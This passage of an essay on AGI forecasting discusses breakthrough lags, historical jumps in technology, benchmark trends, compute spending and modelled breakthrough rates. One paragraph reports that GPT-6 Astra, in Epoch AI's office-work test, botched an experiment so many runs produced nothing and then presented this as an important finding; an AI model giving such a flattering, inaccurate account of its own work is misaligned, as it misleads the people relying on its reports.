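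This is a good reason to expect a comparable step to take less than five years, but ChatGPT was not AGI. If LLMs reach AGI, they will have done so more than nine years after the transformer, even with unprecedented spending. As a precedent for the whole lag from breakthrough to AGI, the transformer therefore suggests a much longer one than Alexander's five years.

Researchers also had to learn how to use the transformer well. They found ways to handle long inputs and trained chatbots on human ratings. They didn't discover until 2022 that their models were too large for the amount of training data, partly because detecting the mistake required many expensive training runs. A new method would bring its own problems. Existing compute would let researchers run the necessary experiments sooner, but they would still have to think of those experiments.

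Some of today's advantage might not carry over to a new method either. Byrnes notes that chip designers have probably adapted their hardware to transformers since 2019. He guesses that careful engineering can make a hastily written training program up to 20 times more efficient, so the first large run of a new method could waste most of its compute. He expects engineers to find the biggest savings within months. A method that improves more with scale could also look mediocre in a small test, and existing data centres don't help until someone is willing to run a large test.

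If compute keeps accumulating, a later breakthrough should have a shorter lag before AGI. If each year of waiting shortens the lag by three months, a breakthrough that comes ten years later delays AGI by only seven and a half years. The effect fades once scaling is no longer the slowest part of the work, and it depends on companies keeping their data centres running through a long plateau.

### How much warning a short lag leaves

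If the lag between the breakthrough and AGI is at least five years and nobody has made the breakthrough yet, AGI can't arrive by that route in the next five years. With a six-month lag and a breakthrough rate of 10% a year, there is a 14% chance that it arrives within two years. A short lag makes it much harder to rule out AGI in the near future, even when present methods are clearly stuck.

If people are slow to recognise the breakthrough, they will have less warning than the full lag between the breakthrough and AGI. If recognition takes two years, a five-year lag leaves three years to prepare. A one-year lag leaves none, and most people would learn of the breakthrough only when AGI arrived.

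Byrnes expects roughly that outcome. He thinks the decisive method could still be an obscure research topic two years or less before superintelligence, and that its developers might not release a product before then. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could afford the training, so watching the largest data centres would help only slightly. It would help much more on Greenblatt's view, because the first powerful version would need one of those data centres, and less capable versions would already be in use. If Alexander is right, people would have years of steadily improving LLMs as a warning, followed by a pause that they could easily mistake for the end of the danger.

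Byrnes concludes that researchers need to work out how to make such a system safe before it looks relevant to AGI. He roughly guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and thinks even 25 years is soon enough to justify starting now.

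## Whether progress has moved by plateaus and jumps

Steven Byrnes expects a jump, while Scott Alexander expects the pace to stay the same. Both are claims about how technologies improve, so they can be checked against the long record of past progress, including progress in AI.

### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps to learn whether to expect one in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures each jump by how many years early the new level arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

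The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, in 20 of the trends. For many of these jumps, the data were too sparse or uneven to make the earlier trend clear. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century's progress that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

Nuclear weapons were one such jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at once. Another jump came in 1987, with a ceramic superconductor. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The highest temperature at which one worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year,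 and the new ceramic put the record 140 years ahead of that trend. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

Lasting changes of pace like this seem to be common. Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the pace changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, anyone who sees a jump in AI progress should expect further fast progress.

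On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends that looked likely to jump.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts starts from this low rate and asks whether AGI is different enough to be an exception. One argument for an exception, similar to Byrnes's, is that intelligence may have a simple core that someone could discover all at once. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. Another is that developers could quickly run a huge number of copies of the first AGI. But that is true of any software, and a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse and already just as widespread. A third is that humans achieve vastly more than their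 close evolutionary relatives. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so developers who aim at such abilities directly could build useful but weaker versions first.

The group found none of these arguments convincing but called the question open. At the time, it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Grace later concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

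This base rate is good evidence against a jump worth a century of progress, but not against the smaller jumps that would matter in AI. Ryan Greenblatt's 10% estimate was for a jump worth two years of ordinary progress, far too small for AI Impacts to have counted. The average may also be the wrong comparison for Byrnes's scenario. Grace notes that nuclear weapons relied on a newly discovered physical phenomenon, and that by the time people understood that they were possible, they were already worth a huge investment, which the government then made. A simple learning algorithm, discovered when companies already own enormous data centres, would have much in common with nuclear weapons. But we can't infer from a single precedent how often such cases lead to a jump.

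### How the measure can create or hide a jump

The size of a jump depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper, fits the sizes of British warships better, and on that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, if we extend explosives' thousand years of progress as a straight line, nuclear weapons were about three million years early instead of 7,000.

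The choice of what to measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable sped up the sending of a 140-character message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, but a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. So we should expect individual AI benchmarks to jump more often than broad measures of ability.

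Steady progress can also produce a jump when a technology has to pass a threshold before it is useful. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. AI Impacts counts it as a jump in crossing speed equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly far enough. Similarly, an AI agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes each month could be useless for a job until it is reliable enough, and employers would then see a jump even though nobody had made a breakthrough.

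### Deep learning and the transformer

AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, convinced many researchers that deep learning worked. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend in error rates. Grace estimated that it was only a few years ahead, but the contest had started in 2010, so the trend had to be drawn from just two years of results. Chess programs have a much longer record, and their ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of trend stands out. AI Impacts didn't investigate whether AlphaZero, the program Byrnes uses as his model, was a jump.

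The transformer is harder to place because its advantage grows with scale. Josephson (2025) estimated in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that large models using the older design would have needed 10 to 50 times as much compute to do as well. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed about threefold a year, as in the historical estimate cited earlier, the transformer was worth two to three and a half years of progress. That is probably too low, since the threefold rate already includes the transformer's contribution.

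But the gain didn't all arrive in 2017. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines an improvement that saves 10% in a small training run and gives a fourfold gain in one 100,000 times larger. A company that scales up over several years would get that gain gradually. On a graph of capability, the discovery would look like a bend in the trend, even though someone made it on a particular day.

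This affects whether progress seems to come from a few large discoveries or many small ones. Josephson and his colleagues tested improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson concluded that perhaps 99% of the total gain comes from improvements that need scale, nearly all of them the transformer and its derivatives. Gundlach and colleagues had likewise traced most of the measured gain to two changes that help more in larger models.

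The 99% figure understates how much the small discoveries matter to a forecast. Savings multiply, so it is natural to compare them by how many doublings each provides. On that scale, a 3.5-fold gain is between a quarter and a third of the total when combined with a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer. Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. About 13 of the 1.2-fold improvements equal one 10-fold improvement. If companies find them often enough, small improvements can keep a trend going between large ones, so a long wait for the next discovery as large as the transformer need not look like a plateau.

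### Reasoning models and the trend since 2024

There is much more data on the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. METR, which tests AI systems, gives them tasks and records how long human professionals need for each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in early 2026 that put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, so the horizon grows 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

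Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. A year of growth would take that to about 16 hours at the old pace and 52 hours at the new one. METR's researchers can no longer easily tell which figure is closer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in November that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

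Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at working under such limits. If so, the discovery behind reasoning models improved AI mostly on the kinds of tasks developers applied it to.

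The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's broadest measure, combines many benchmarks into one score. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and was about constant before and after. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, possibly because the same discovery reached Anthropic a year later. Many people instead attribute the later speedup to AI agents helping with research. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off improvement doesn't imply that the pace will double again.

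Reasoning models therefore changed the slope of the trend, but no single model leapt far beyond it. Even the change in slope is missing from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't reflect anything the model learns in later training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

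| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (the first reasoning model) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (its successor) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (a larger model without reasoning) | 0.876 | 137 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's finished models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though pretraining had changed little. Someone who looked only at the loss would have missed this improvement and concluded that OpenAI was stuck.

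*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate. The capability index didn't speed up to the same degree. Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. If the fall is real, pretraining has gone from a near-plateau to its fastest progress on record without any publicly known breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

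### The plateau premise in late 2026

The plateau premise would be much harder to defend if present methods had overcome the obstacle that was supposed to keep them from AGI. They have clearly overcome some proposed obstacles. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required original reasoning sustained over a long argument, and in November Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Forecasters who thought that LLMs could only recombine known results should now think it much more likely that present methods will be enough for AGI. The results have less bearing on obstacles outside mathematics and theory. A computer or an expert can check a proof, so training on checkable problems should help most with this kind of work. Proving theorems doesn't address LeCun's objection, which was about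 predicting the physical world.

Kaplan's essay is evidence against a different version of the plateau, in which AI stalls because companies can't keep making training runs larger. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the later stages of training. That is less than five times the compute used for GPT-4, a model from early 2023. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), cautioned that the very strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as final training runs.

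So the methods are still producing improvements, and these don't depend on ever larger runs. Anthropic's unreleased models are further evidence of this. The best one in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 169.9 for Fable 5, which was released in June. This makes an imminent stall less likely, but it doesn't show whether the improvements will lead all the way to AGI.

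The best evidence that something may still be missing comes from ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in the first round. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

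The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a human designer made a simple one. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

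Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic closed about half of the remaining gap with one release. Such a gain would be unlikely if progress had met a fixed obstacle, though the second half of the gap may be harder to close than the first.

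Learning on the job, which is on Hassabis's list of unsolved problems, is a more specific candidate for the missing ingredient. A new employee makes mistakes, gets feedback and is much better after six months. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or on rereading its earlier work. The cluttered chart suggests that a model can't yet learn from examples alone what a new colleague would learn from them.

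It is unclear whether the remedy requires a breakthrough. Suppose a worker takes in 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That comes to 1.2 million tokens in a month and about 44 million in three years. If models learn to make good use of a record that long, more memory and suitable training might be enough. If they can read it all and still repeat the same mistakes, the case that a breakthrough is needed becomes much stronger.

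### Telling a plateau from steady progress

Benchmarks can't settle the question because their scores may flatten while AI is still improving, and may rise even when it has a fundamental limit. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates the first problem using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Scores flattened because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%.

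The second problem is that people build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade, and developers can train on similar ones. A combined index inherits this bias and also hides differences between models on particular kinds of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported in the autumn that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Their successors roughly tie on the index but were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's office tasks.

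*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing AI on problems that nobody has solved. Such problems have no answer to memorise and no artificial ceiling, but tests built on them favour fields where people can recognise a correct solution.

More informative tests would look at what a plateau should prevent:

- **Open-ended work.** If present methods lead to AGI, scores on work like Epoch AI's should keep rising until models pass one kind of task after another. This has begun in a small way, since Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. On a plateau, well-defined tasks would keep improving while judgement stayed below the standard.
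- **Improvement with experience.** The same model, with no retraining, should make fewer mistakes in its sixth month on a job than in its first.
- **Gains outside the training.** WeirdML V2 was useful because it measured abilities that developers hadn't targeted. Faster progress on tests like this would suggest general improvement, while gains that stop at the edge of what companies train for would suggest a limit.
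- **The human share of discoveries.** Alpöge guided Claude for months. If researchers have to contribute less and less to results of similar difficulty, whatever they were supplying is probably not a permanent gap.

A forecaster can learn much more from such tests than from a rising index, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. The forecaster starts with the earlier assumption of a 40% chance that present methods are enough, and might think the index is 95% likely to keep rising next year if they are enough and 90% likely if they aren't. Seeing it rise would then raise the 40% only to 41%.

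Suppose models have a 60% chance of passing all of Epoch AI's tasks within a year if present methods are enough, but only a 20% chance if they aren't. A pass would then raise the probability that present methods are enough from 40% to 67%, and a failure would lower it to 25%.

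## What investment does to the breakthrough rate

Most of the worked examples so far assume that forecasters can learn about the breakthrough rate but that nobody can change it. But AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and some of that money pays people to look for new methods. If spending raises the rate, the breakthrough is most likely to come during the spending boom, and a forecaster has to make an assumption about the rate afterwards.

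### What the money buys

Investment could raise the breakthrough rate by paying for more researchers, more experiments and larger tests. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026) reports that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years.

Experiments use more compute than anything else at the leading companies. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that about 50% of their compute goes to research, 10% to developing the models they release and 40% to serving customers. Researchers use the 50% to test new designs, mixtures of training data and settings.

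Larger tests matter because a university group could easily dismiss an idea that, like the transformer, shows most of its advantage at scale.

Total spending still overstates the effort to find a replacement for LLMs, since most of these experiments are meant to improve LLMs. Later discoveries also tend to be harder, so the number of researchers has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Todd expects that growth to be difficult beyond the early 2030s unless AI can take over some of the work.

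By Todd's count, a new driver of progress, such as training models to reason, has recently appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance like the transformer about once a decade. Training compute has meanwhile grown more than fourfold a year. Perhaps extra money speeds up discovery a great deal, but harder problems cancel the gain. If so, the rate of discovery will fall when budgets stop growing. Or perhaps money never made much difference, in which case the rate will stay about the same. There have been too few large advances to tell which explanation is right, so a forecaster has to consider what kind of discovery is missing.

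### A discovery that needs little money

Steven Byrnes expects a kind of breakthrough that needs hardly any money. In *Foom & Doom 1*, his June 2025 essay arguing for a very short lag, he wrote that the path to AGI is "bottlenecked by researchers playing with toy models". In his view, these researchers don't need large data centres, and he expects that once their method works, its developers won't have to raise money for more compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he had already given a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, a high-end gaming PC of the time could run a human-level AGI.

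If Byrnes is right, investment booms and crashes have little effect on when the discovery comes. One commenter on his essay found this reassuring. If LLMs won't reach AGI, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm.

Another participant replied that compute has only recently become cheap enough for this kind of research. A training run that uses about as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime cost around $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 in 2030. A group with $1 million could afford five such runs in 2025 and 33 in 2030. Byrnes estimates that a run needs only about a fifteenth as much compute, which would cost $13,000 at the 2025 price.

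This is a good answer to the argument from neuroscience's age, because most of the field's failures came when nobody could afford to test an idea at this scale. It also suggests that the number of groups able to look for a brain-like method will keep growing after the largest companies stop raising their budgets. But the participant thought that cheap compute and rising investment alone justified at most about a 25% chance of a breakthrough within ten years, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 2.9% a year.

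### How fast compute grows when spending doesn't

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated what would happen to training compute if AI companies could no longer increase their spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Nesov expected a data centre in Abilene, Texas, to give the company 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would multiply the computing power of the largest training system by about 160 in four years, or by 3.55 each year.

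Most of this growth came from spending, since cheaper hardware let the same money buy only about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Staying on trend would require the cost of the largest system to rise from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" but thought nobody would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become far more capable by then.

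If spending stops rising in 2028, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year from then on. From 2022 to 2028 it would have grown 3.55⁶-fold, or about 2,000-fold. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower pace would take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years, until about 2050.

A small change in the slower growth rate moves this date a lot. In the discussion below the essay, Nesov and a commenter agreed that 1.55-fold a year was plausible. Nesov allowed for spending to keep rising by 10% a year, while the commenter assumed that each year factories would make 1.3 times as many chips and the chips would be 1.2 times as good. At 1.55-fold, the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. Another participant suggested that even the 1.4-fold improvement could disappear if chip designers' sales stop growing, because designers may need ever larger research budgets to keep improving their products.

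Turning slower compute growth into a breakthrough rate requires a further assumption. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has the same chance of producing the breakthrough, much as in one of Tom Davidson's definitions of a trial. The rate is then proportional to the logarithm of yearly compute growth. If it is 8% while compute grows 3.55-fold, it falls to

0.08 × ln 1.4 / ln 3.55 = 2.1%

when compute grows 1.4-fold, or to 2.8% with 1.55-fold growth.

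But if the rate depends on how many experiments researchers run each year, it would keep rising, because they would still get more compute every year. A halt in spending growth lowers the breakthrough rate only if the difficulty of finding new ideas increases too fast for the remaining growth in compute to offset.

### Spending and supply in late 2026

Companies have raised their total spending quickly since Nesov's calculation. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts 2026 spending at $777 billion, about the cost of the single training system that Nesov thought nobody would build in 2030.

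Forecasters disagree about how long spending will keep growing. Vanguard reports a consensus that it will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely change until 2030, so it would level off slightly earlier than Nesov assumed. Dylan Patel expects more than $2 trillion in 2028. Analysts' recent forecasts have been too low, and TrendForce had to raise its growth forecast for 2027 from 50%. But investors are nervous. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% in July after the company announced a record profit and higher spending.

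Chip supply may limit growth before investors do. In June, the head of TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (Tom's Hardware) put the company's investment for 2026 at close to $64 billion, amid a shortage of chipmaking tools. TSMC can't expand much faster than its suppliers. One of them, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

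Todd estimates that ASML's output may limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, compute grows by a little over 50% a year, close to the 1.55-fold growth in the discussion of Nesov's essay. Dylan Patel's forecasts also imply a gradual slowdown. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029, so growth in the yearly additions slows from 67% to 40% and then to about 35%.

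Epoch AI expected a slowdown for a related reason. Investors want to see what one round of spending achieves before paying for the next, and bigger projects take longer to build. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a new chip factory takes four or five years. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this delay, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to around 2035. The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each went from about 2 gigawatts to more than 5, according to Dylan Patel.

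The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Nesov's expectation of a slowdown around the end of the decade, though more because of a shortage of chips than a shortage of money. The cause matters for the breakthrough rate because companies that can't get enough chips can still hire researchers, while companies that lose their investors may have to cut back on both chips and researchers.

Nesov's figures for individual models have held up less well. He calculated that the hardware of 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than a fortieth as many, based on Jared Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶. Dylan Patel said Anthropic's pretraining run for Mythos never used more than about 200 megawatts, although the company had gigawatts. So companies could still enlarge their training runs for some time after their total compute stops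 growing quickly, but this would leave fewer machines for experiments.

### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI agents. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E. The percentage improvement in A each year is proportional to

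E^λ / A^β.

λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If E stays the same, progress slows as A rises. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, companies have to increase E at a steady percentage rate too. If compute grows half as fast, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too, and so does the growth rate of time horizons.

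Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Whitfill's team inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks and didn't consider the evidence decisive.

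One projection based future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace forecast for 2029 to 2030. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches the harder target later, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

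The seven-year figure is out of date. It relies on METR's original doubling time of seven months, but Todd puts the recent one at about four. He reports that in September 2026 models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings from three hours. Models would reach month-long tasks in early 2030 at the old pace but in the summer of 2028 at the new one, when the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast would barely have begun. Slower compute would still cause delays at the faster pace, but to longer tasks than the ones Whitfill and colleagues chose.

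The model's assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research matters more for forecasting a breakthrough. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AIs doing research improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. It also leaves out human researchers, although the result is the same if growth in their numbers slows in step with growth in compute. The model also treats progress as many small improvements that add up. If AGI depends on one discovery that someone could make with a few cheap training runs, as Byrnes believes, a shortage of compute for large experiments would hardly affect when AGI arrives.

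### By about 2030, or much later

If fast progress needs fast-growing inputs, and those inputs can't keep growing that fast much beyond 2030, AGI should arrive either by about then or much later. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) summarizes this as "this decade or bust". Patel argued that chips, power and even the size of the economy would stop training compute from growing fourfold a year past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easy improvements, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters".

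Todd makes a similar argument but expects a gentler slowdown. He thinks progress that used to take two years would take three to five if compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the number of researchers also slowed sharply. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028 to 2032, he expects its chance of arriving in any given year to fall "substantially", but gradually.

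Todd's own rough probabilities imply a yearly rate that falls less than that suggests. He gives 40% to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the 40% covers October 2026 to the end of 2029, the yearly rate is about 16% in that period and about 12% from 2030 to 2035. Most of the fall would then come after 2035, though Todd warns that he could easily move his probabilities by 25 percentage points.

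Patel also qualified his slogan, saying he meant a lower chance per year. He thought there was an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. He considered this ability a huge missing piece, so by his own estimate it was as likely as not to arrive only after the yearly probability had crashed. His reason for choosing 2032 was that seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and it did not involve spending.

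Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated short forecasts with Abram Demski, accepts that the chance of AGI may be temporarily high and then decline, but he doesn't see why it should decline sharply. Companies may take longer than expected to build up their resources, or to use them for the right research. An idea from the boom may take years to implement, or may lead to further ideas. All of this would spread the boom's effects over a longer period.

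He allows for a forecast with two peaks and a dip between them only if someone has a specific method that should work soon and whose failure would rule out every similar method. He said nobody had ever convincingly described such a method to him.

Some people expect LLMs to reach AGI incrementally, through scaling. Progress on that route depends directly on larger systems, so a sharp fall in the yearly chance of reaching AGI is easier to defend there when investment slows. It is harder to defend on the breakthrough route, because a researcher with a promising new idea in 2030 will still have it when data centres stop growing.

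A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* also thought that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, research progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use the machines they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

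In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, if experiment compute has been growing 3.55-fold a year and then stops growing, the pace of algorithmic progress halves after 1 / (λ × ln 3.55) years. If λ is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the speed of research, and the pace halves in less than ten months. If λ is 0.3, doubling the experiments makes research only 23% faster, and the pace takes 2.6 years to halve. So the commenter's guess is reasonable if extra experiments speed up research only modestly, as they would if companies ran the most promising ones first.

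In the same equation, progress slows more gradually over time. Falling to a quarter of the original pace takes three times as long as falling to half, which would be six to nine years if the commenter's guess is right. This supports Benson-Tilsen's objection to the idea of a sudden fall, but not the idea that halting investment would make little difference.

### What a falling rate does to the date

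Suppose the breakthrough rate is 8% a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. To see how much the shape of the decline matters, we can compare four paths after that. The rate may stay at 8%, drop at once to 2%, fall in a straight line to 2% between the start of 2031 and the end of 2036, or follow the curve in the equation, halving after two and a half years and stopping at 2%.

| Breakthrough rate after 2030 | Chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median date | 90% chance by |
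|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 8% | 27% | 55% | 2035 | 2055 |
| Drops to 2% at once | 27% | 36% | Late 2049 | 2130 |
| Falls to 2% in a straight line | 27% | 46% | 2040 | 2121 |
| Follows the curve to 2% | 27% | 43% | 2043 | 2123 |

The sudden drop delays the median by 14 years, while the straight-line decline delays it by only five. The chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030 is 27%, so it must rise another 23 percentage points to reach 50%. At a rate of 2% a year, that takes almost 19 years. Each extra year that the rate stays at 8% before dropping makes the median three years earlier. If the slowdown takes two years to affect research, for instance, the median is 2043 instead of 2049.

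The rate after the boom matters just as much. If the rate drops immediately to 4% instead of 2%, the median is 2040, the same as with the straight-line decline. The dates in the last column mean very little once the rate has fallen, because nobody can expect it to stay at 2% for most of a century.

If a forecaster's rate before 2031 is more than about 17%, the decline doesn't affect the median, because the chance of a breakthrough passes 50% before the end of 2030. The "by 2030 or much later" argument therefore gives an early median only to forecasters who already think the breakthrough will probably come this decade, and gives a later one to anyone less optimistic.

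These dates are for the breakthrough alone, and a forecast for AGI must also include the lag and the incremental route. The earlier example assumed a three-year lag and a 40% chance, spread over ten years, that present methods are enough. With a constant 8% breakthrough rate, the median date for AGI is then spring 2034. If the breakthrough rate drops to 2% at the end of 2030, the median moves by only about three months, because the incremental route supplies much of the probability still needed to reach 50%. But present methods may need growing investment even more than the search for a breakthrough does. If the incremental route also closes at the end of 2030, it contributes only 16% instead of 40%, and the median moves to late 2043.

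## How pressure for returns affects research and forecasts

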